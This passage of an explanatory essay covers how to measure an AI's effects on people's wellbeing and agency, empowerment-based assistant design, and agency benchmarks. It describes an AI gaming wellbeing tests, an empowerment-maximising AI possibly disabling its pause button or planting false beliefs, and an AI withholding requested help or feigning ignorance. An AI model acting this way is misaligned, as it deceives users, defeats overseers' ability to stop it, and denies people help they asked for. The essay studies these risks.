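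Dropout and comparisons between subgroups also increase the number of participants needed. If only 71% of people answer the final survey, as happened in that study's follow-up, researchers must recruit about 2,250 per group to end up with 1,600. Testing whether an effect is 0.1 larger in the younger half of participants than in the older half, for example, takes about four times as many people as detecting an overall effect of 0.1.

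A trial that finds no effect must also be large to be reassuring. Even if the group averages were identical, a trial with 500 people per group could not rule out a harm of about 0.12 standard deviations. With 1,600 per group, it would rule out harms above about 0.07.

### Slow effects and disappearing comparison groups

Suppose a caretaker AI reduced people's wellbeing by 0.02 standard deviations a year. A one-year trial would need 40,000 people per group to detect this. A five-year trial would need only 1,600 per group, because the loss would have grown to 0.1 standard deviations, and a ten-year trial would need 400. Long trials are therefore better than huge ones for detecting slow effects, though participants drop out and the AI will be a different system by year ten.

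As AI use spreads, there may be nobody left to compare users with. More than a billion people already use AI, and those who avoid it differ from everyone else in other ways. Researchers could pay randomly chosen people to go without it, but the results would become harder to interpret as society reorganised around AI. If banks and doctors dealt mainly with AI assistants, a person without one would struggle even if she had kept all her skills. Her difficulties would come from exclusion, and they would make AI look better for people than it was.

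Researchers could assign whole towns or workplaces at random to get a new system early or late, so that neighbours or colleagues have it or lack it together. But people in the same place resemble one another, so each person adds less information. In workplaces of 50 people, if 2% of the variation in wellbeing lies between workplaces, a trial needs about twice as many people as one that assigns individuals at random. The late group also gets the system eventually, so this method can measure effects over a year or two but not over a lifetime.

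Fixed standards would help researchers detect a long-term decline. They could record now how well people of different ages write a letter, plan a week or spot a bad argument without help, then give equivalent tasks to people of the same ages in 2036. Comparing users only with one another would miss a decline that everyone shared. Schooling and health will also change over those ten years, so researchers could find a decline without being able to show that AI caused it.

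### Birth rates

Breeding can reflect welfare in animals. Some captive animals fail to breed, and *Benefits of a Ball and Chain*, a study of farmed mink, reports growing evidence that enrichment improves reproduction. This does not by itself show that falling human birth rates are a sign that comfort is bad for us.

Falling birth rates are harder to interpret in humans than in mink, because humans use contraception. Birth rates in rich countries began to fall long before anyone had an AI assistant, as child deaths became rarer and women gained education and control over when to have children. Housing costs and the age at which people find partners matter too. Some of these changes gave people *more* agency, so fewer births could mean the opposite of what the zoo comparison suggests. It would be more useful to measure the gap between how many children people want and how many they have, and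 to check whether it widens faster among those who rely heavily on AI. Even if it does, the causation could run the other way, because people who want children and can't have them might turn to AI for company.

### When an indicator becomes a target

An AI that learned of any of these measures could improve the score without restoring agency. It might coach its user the week before her skills test, or make obvious mistakes for her to catch so that she seemed alert. It could raise her variety score by signing her up for a pottery class she never asked for. This could happen without anyone intending it if a company trained the system on the results or kept whichever version scored best.

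To reduce the risk, testers independent of the company could keep some measures out of training, change the tasks, and compare the scores with how people cope in events that are hard to stage, such as real breakdowns of the system. If unaided scores rose year after year while people did worse in each breakdown, the test would no longer be measuring how well people manage without the system.

Secrecy and close observation also create a risk. A full set of measures would record what a person does all day, how she feels and what she can't manage alone. Whoever held that record would know how to influence her, so an attempt to detect domination could make it easier. Testing only a random sample of willing users would limit this risk, and a few thousand people would be enough to detect most of the effects researchers have looked for so far.

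## Designing AI to help without taking over

An AI that maximises measured welfare has no reason to leave people anything to do. Some researchers have therefore proposed that it should instead aim to increase how much people's own actions can affect what happens to them. Others test whether today's assistants leave decisions and learning to their users, and AI developers have published rules about users' reliance on AI.

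### Empowerment in bits

In 2005 Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv defined a quantity they called empowerment. It is the largest possible mutual information between a person's actions and her later situation. Mutual information is how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. If A is her actions and S is her later situation, then

empowerment = max [H(S) − H(S | A)].

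H(S) is the uncertainty, in bits, about where she will end up. H(S | A) is the uncertainty that remains after learning what she did. The maximum is over all the ways she could choose her actions.

Suppose a woman stands in a hallway with eight locked doors, each leading to a different room. If a helper takes her to the dining room whatever she does, she can reach only one room, so her empowerment is log₂ 1 = 0 bits. If the helper unlocks all eight doors, her empowerment is log₂ 8 = 3 bits. If two of the doors led to the same room, she could reach only seven rooms, and her empowerment would be log₂ 7, or about 2.8 bits. If every door opened onto a random room, her empowerment would be 0 bits, because her choice of door wouldn't affect where she ended up.

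### Clearing the path

In *AvE*, Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020) propose training assistants to increase human empowerment. They contrast a robot that carries a person down a blocked hallway with one that moves the obstacles so that she can walk. The second robot doesn't need to know where she is going.

They first tested the idea in a simulated grid. Four blocks trapped a simulated person, and an assistant could move the blocks but couldn't see which square she wanted to reach. Some assistants tried to infer her goal from her movements.

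| Assistant | How often she reached her goal | Average steps when she did |
|---|---|---|
| Infers her goal from a shortlist of two that includes it | 100% | 2.6 |
| Infers her goal from a shortlist of two that omits it | 55% | 3.3 |
| Infers her goal from every possible square | 50% | 2.3 |
| Maximises her empowerment | 100% | 4.8 |

The assistant that tried to infer the person's goal failed when it put a block on the square she wanted. She then waited beside the block, which gave the assistant no further clue about her goal. The empowering assistant was slower but never trapped her.

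In a second test, 20 people tried to land a spacecraft in a game, helped by an AI copilot that couldn't see the landing site. One version of the copilot was trained with a bonus for keeping the craft controllable. It estimated controllability by simulating ten random flights and measuring how widely their end points varied. People landed successfully 33% of the time with this version and 17% with a version trained without the bonus. They also rated their control higher with the bonus version (4.7 against 3.6 out of 7), but that difference could be due to chance because the researchers asked many questions.

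The hallway comparison makes empowerment look better suited to the problem than it is. A robot that carried the woman to whichever room she named would also give her 3 bits, since her choice would still determine the outcome. Empowerment measures control, regardless of who does the work. A caretaker AI that obeyed every command could therefore score perfectly and still leave her with no skills or achievements of her own.

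### From simulated kitchens to programmers

Calculating the most influence a person could have, across everything they might do, is very hard in a complicated world. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers, Ellis and colleagues, 2024) instead uses "effective empowerment", which measures only the influence of actions the person actually tends to take. The method was tested in Overcooked, a cooking game, with a simulated cook rather than real people. In a cramped kitchen, the team scored 91 with an assistant using this measure, 39 with one that inferred the cook's aims, and 5 with one using Du and colleagues' method. With a helper that moved at random, the team scored 69, higher than with either of the last two.

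Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, applied the idea to language models that suggest code as a programmer types. They reasoned that a programmer has little influence over the future while writing predictable code, because almost anyone would write the same thing next. The assistant should write that code and stop where the program could go several ways. To train it, they took programs that were already complete and used a language model to estimate how likely each continuation was. From a given point, the assistant learned to suggest the longest continuation whose probability stayed above

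2^(−η),

where η is a threshold that the researchers choose. With η at 0.32, as in their simulations, the continuation had to be at least 80% likely. With η at 4, as in their study of real programmers, about 6% was enough.

Eighteen people tried this assistant and an untrained one without knowing which was which, and fourteen preferred the trained one. It made about 208 suggestions per person, compared with 333 for the untrained one, and its suggestions were about half as long. People accepted 8.1% of its suggestions, compared with 6.2% of the untrained assistant's, and later deleted less of what they had accepted.

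The participants may have liked being interrupted less. The study also didn't check whether they could program better or worse afterwards. People shouldn't always hand over predictable code, because a beginner's loops are easy to predict and she may need to practise writing them. Someone who wants to learn would need a different rule for when the assistant should stop.

### Power over a longer life

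Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, measure something slightly different, which is how many goals a person could reach and how reliably. With their preferred setting, her power is

W = log₂ Σ V(g)²,

where V(g) is her chance of achieving goal g if she pursues it. Squaring favours reliable options. Someone who can choose between two certain outcomes has log₂ 2 = 1 bit. Someone who can choose between two coin tosses, with four possible results in all, has log₂ (4 × ¼) = 0 bits.

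Their measure also accounts for human error. An AI that maximised the original empowerment measure would offer as many options as possible, but people choose badly from long menus. Heitzig and Potham calculate that their AI would offer about e^β − 1 options, where β is how reliably the person picks what she wants. That is about six options at β = 2 and nineteen at β = 3. If she made mistakes 10% of the time, the AI would ask her to confirm a command twice before obeying. It would always obey in the end, because otherwise she would never have had the choice.

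The method was tested in a small simulated grid where a locked door separated a person from her goal. In all five training runs, the robot fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of her way, although nobody had told it where she wanted to go.

Heitzig and Potham expect such an AI to teach people useful skills, but they haven't tested this. To reduce dependence, they also suggest making the AI plan as if it might one day start acting at random or against people's power. The AI would then have a reason to prepare people for its own failure, unlike the AI in the paperwork example. This proposal therefore addresses lost capacity more directly than the others.

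Designing an AI to empower people could make domination worse. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that an AI might disable its own pause button if it estimated that it greatly empowered people, because pausing it would reduce their power. It might also give people false beliefs about one another if that helped them reach more goals. People who couldn't stop such an AI would depend entirely on its goodwill, no matter how many options it gave them.

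### Options that aren't worth having

The main objection to empowerment is that it counts options regardless of their value. A choice among 1,024 shampoos counts as 10 bits, while a choice between staying near a dying parent and taking a job abroad counts as only one. Many good things also reduce a person's options. Myers and colleagues point out that a couple who have a child can travel to fewer places, and that an assistant shouldn't obstruct them for that reason. A similar problem arose in the spacecraft game when Du and colleagues gave the bonus for control too much weight. The copilot overrode the pilot and hovered, presumably because landing would have limited where the craft could go next.

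Myers and colleagues prove that, over a long enough period, increasing effective empowerment raises a lower bound on how well people achieve what they want on average. But they assume that a person is equally likely to want any situation, which contradicts the objection.

A designer could instead weight each option by its value to the person, much as Mitelut and colleagues do in their proposed term for agency. But the AI would then have to work out what she values, and researchers turned to empowerment largely to avoid that problem. As a compromise, Du and colleagues suggest that the AI infer her goals when they are clear and protect her options when they aren't.

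### Empowering one person at another's expense

In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) added a bystander to the simulated grid. An assistant trained to maximise its user's empowerment left the bystander with less empowerment than a randomly acting assistant did in 27% to 56% of layouts, depending on what the assistant could do. Sometimes it stayed on the bystander's goal or left the bystander shut in a corner.

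Assistants that inferred the user's goal, which is the usual approach, did more damage than those that aimed to empower the user. With the goal-inferring assistants, bystanders lost empowerment in 49% to 96% of layouts. The highest figure came from assistants that could freeze the bystander for a few moves. Yang and colleagues think those assistants treated the bystander's movements as interference. The results are therefore an objection to helping one person in a shared space, whichever of the two methods the assistant uses.

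Yang and colleagues also tried maximising the sum of both people's empowerment. This improved the bystander's position in 52% of the layouts where the bystander had been losing out, and made no clear difference in the rest. But the user achieved significantly less. Heitzig and Potham's formula gives more weight to people with less power. Each person's score is −2^(−W), where W is their power in bits, so taking someone from 1 bit to 0 lowers their score by half a point. Someone who already has 1 bit can never gain as much as half a point, no matter how much power they're given. An AI that followed this rule couldn't justify taking away one person's last choice by giving more to someone who already had one.

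### Do today's assistants support agency?

The assistants people mostly use were not trained to maximise empowerment. *HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tested 25 of them on six kinds of behaviour, with 500 simulated requests per behaviour. Another AI model marked the answers.

| Behaviour | Example of a test | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Respecting unusual values | The user cares more about palindromes than money | 42% |
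| Correcting misinformation | One claim in a long paragraph is false | 40% |
| Leaving important decisions to the user | The user asks the AI to decide whether she should quit her job | 39% |
| Encouraging learning | A student asks for guidance without the answer | 34% |
| Keeping social boundaries | The user asks the AI to be her boyfriend | 33% |
| Asking clarifying questions | The request lacks a crucial detail | 24% |

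More capable models didn't always do better. Claude 3.5 Haiku scored 94% on social boundaries, but the later Claude 4 Sonnet scored 13%. Sturgeon and colleagues conclude that developers can't rely on general progress to improve support for agency. They also warn developers not to optimise for the scores, because a measure becomes less reliable once it is a target (Goodhart's law).

A newer benchmark, described in *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026), tests longer conversations. Across 48,540 simulated conversations, ten models showed the desired behaviour in 69% of the relevant tests and avoided harmful behaviour in 53%. They did worst on learning, with 46% and 16%, and scored 56% and 44% on agency and purpose. ImpactBench includes criteria adapted from HumanAgencyBench but scores them differently, so comparing the two sets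 of results can't show whether models have improved.

Some failures happened after users pressured the model. One simulated user asked GPT-5.6 Terra for help weighing a job offer. The model set out the considerations until the user lost patience and demanded an answer, then wrote "Turn down this offer." In another conversation, a student with a deadline got Claude Sonnet 5 to write an entire essay. The benchmark counted both conversations as failures even though the users got what they asked for.

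HumanAgencyBench has the same tension. Its learning test rewards a model for following a student's request not to give the answer, while its decision test rewards a model for resisting a user's request to decide for them. Sturgeon and colleagues recognise that some users would prefer an assistant with lower scores. When Archiwaranguprok and colleagues compared experts' ratings on four of their criteria, the experts agreed least about whether a model had supported learning.

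Both benchmarks grade what an AI writes to an imaginary user, so they can't show how its help affects real people. *ComBodied Agents* (2026) proposes asking whether repeated help leaves a user more or less able to act alone. Answering that would require testing users without the AI over months.

### Developers' rules on reliance

Under the constitution Anthropic published in January 2026 to describe how it wants Claude to behave, Claude should not encourage people to use it or rely on it more than is in their genuine interest. Reliance is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. For example, Claude can write code for someone who doesn't want to learn how to write it herself, but if she has said that she wants to improve, Claude should take that into account. Claude can also give emotional support while showing that it cares whether the person has other people to turn to.

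In October 2025, OpenAI added a section on real-world relationships to the Model Spec, the rules it sets for its models. The section discourages language that could isolate users or make them emotionally reliant on the assistant, even if they think of it as a companion.

Anthropic's test is close to Ryan and Deci's view that a person can depend on someone else willingly. The test allows people to give up skills they don't want, and it would rule out reliance they regret. But people may endorse reliance only because they have adapted to it. The test also doesn't settle hard cases like that of the student with the deadline, who wanted an essay and hadn't said she wanted to learn, even though her course presumably existed to teach her.

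Models don't always behave as such rules require. In ImpactBench, they avoided inviting the user to keep talking or come back in only 1.7% of the tests of that behaviour. That criterion may be too strict, since a friendly offer of further help could count as a failure.

### What designers can take from enrichment

Designers can draw some practical rules from animal enrichment, but they should check each one with real users, because enrichment doesn't always help animals and sometimes leaves them worse off.

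Outcomes should depend on what the person does, as they did for the infant monkeys that worked their own feeders. An AI that helps someone plan a party could start from her ideas, show her what each would involve and update the plan when she changes it. Giving her a finished plan to approve would leave her much less to do. Her choices must also affect the plan, since settings that do nothing can make people feel in control when they aren't.

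A challenge should be hard enough to need skill but still solvable. For a person learning to cook, an AI might suggest a dish slightly harder than any she has managed before and speak up only if she is about to ruin it. The hints that protected the Turkish pupils' learning worked similarly. The AI should give more help when she is stuck, because she could learn from repeated failure that effort is useless.

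People should also be able to refuse help and have that refusal last. *A Life of Its Own* (2026) examined the code of twelve projects, including AI companions and assistants. In some, a timer activates the AI while the user is away, and the AI decides whether to message her. If she tells it to stop, some systems enforce this in code, while others only add her request to the model's instructions. She can't tell from the conversation which kind she has. If the worry is domination, she needs the first kind, because her refusal then doesn't depend on whether the model follows the instruction.

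### Withholding help is also paternalism

Suppose a woman's house has burned down and her insurer has rejected her claim. She asks an AI to write her appeal. The AI could do it in a minute, but it asks what she thinks the strongest argument is, because it has concluded that she would benefit from working it out.

A caretaker that holds back help for a person's own good puts its idea of their good ahead of their choices, just like one that does everything for them, so the design seems to repeat the problem it was supposed to solve. Holding back may be worse, because it ignores an explicit request from a competent adult. The AI also decides which difficulties the person will face, which gives it more control over their life than a tool that does as it is told. Anyone worried about domination should object to that, even if the AI is right about what would benefit the person.

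If an AI withheld help to keep people challenged, the burden would fall unevenly. A rich woman with a legal problem could hire a lawyer, while a poor one would have to work it out herself. Someone with dyslexia or a sick child may already have all the challenge she can manage. Zookeepers hide food in trees partly because animals can't ask for what they want or leave. Most people can do both, so the main reason for managing an animal's difficulties doesn't apply to them.

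Staged difficulty raises a further problem if it involves pretence. An AI might claim not to know an answer so that its user gets the satisfaction of finding it. Like the couple in Vonnegut's zoo, she would be proud of something that wasn't what she thought it was. If she discovered the trick, she might also doubt her real successes.

The part of the objection about pretence has a fairly good answer, because artificial difficulty doesn't require deception. Someone doing a crossword knows the setter has the answers and enjoys it anyway. An AI can likewise say openly that it knows the answer and will give it whenever the person asks. But it can't honestly make someone feel needed when they aren't.

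### Letting people decide how much help they get

The most direct reply to the charge of paternalism is to let people choose how much help they get. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes a scale by Feng and colleagues that ranks AI agents by the user's role instead of the AI's abilities. At the first level, the user is an operator, who does the long-term planning and calls on the agent when she wants support. A person could choose that level for writing a novel and hand over her tax return completely.

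However, her wishes may conflict over time. Suppose she tells the AI in January to give her only hints with her Spanish, then asks for a full translation on a tired evening in March. If the AI refuses, it holds her to a preference she may no longer have. If it complies without comment, her January instruction has no effect. A reasonable compromise is to remind her once and then do as she asks, much as Heitzig and Potham's AI would check a command before obeying it.

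Letting people choose is less reassuring if they don't foresee what they will lose. Information can help without restricting anyone, as the feedback in Maier and colleagues' fractions experiment did. Sharma and colleagues suggest that assistants could check in with users from time to time, as people do in relationships. They also think public comparisons of how different assistants affect users would make consent better informed. In a check-in, for instance, an assistant could tell a user that she hasn't written a letter herself since May and ask whether she minds. If she doesn't, she could carry on as before.

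Another reply is to separate help with hardship from help with activities that people value. An AI would fix the boiler and write the insurance appeal right away, but would ask before taking over someone's garden. This fits the evidence from cash payments and retirement, which often helped people by removing a burden. The woman with the rejected claim would also get her appeal written without an unwanted lesson.

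It is hard to tell which activities a person values and which are only chores. Cooking is a chore for some people and a passion for others, and it can be both for the same person in one week. People can also be wrong about what they will miss. Few of the refugees in Bangladesh would probably have listed survey work among the activities they valued, yet it helped them. An AI that sorted tasks by itself would reintroduce paternalism, so it would have to ask people what they want to keep doing, and sometimes suggest that they try a task themselves before giving it up.

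Combining these replies seems better than relying on any one. An assistant could help fully by default, help less with activities the person has said she cares about, tell her what she has stopped doing, and always give way if she insists. That would prevent most of the paternalism, but a well-informed person could still hand over everything. If agency is part of wellbeing regardless of how she feels, she would lose something by doing so. Stopping her would require the authority to overrule her about her own life, which an AI company has no obvious claim to.

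Withholding help doesn't always require such authority, and in some cases someone else already has it. Teachers refuse to give children the answers, as parents expect them to. A hospital can require doctors to do some colonoscopies without AI because patients will need them to spot adenomas when the system fails. The hospital doesn't have to claim that the practice is good for the doctors. That argument applies only to skills that other people's safety depends on, so it doesn't justify making people cook their own dinner.
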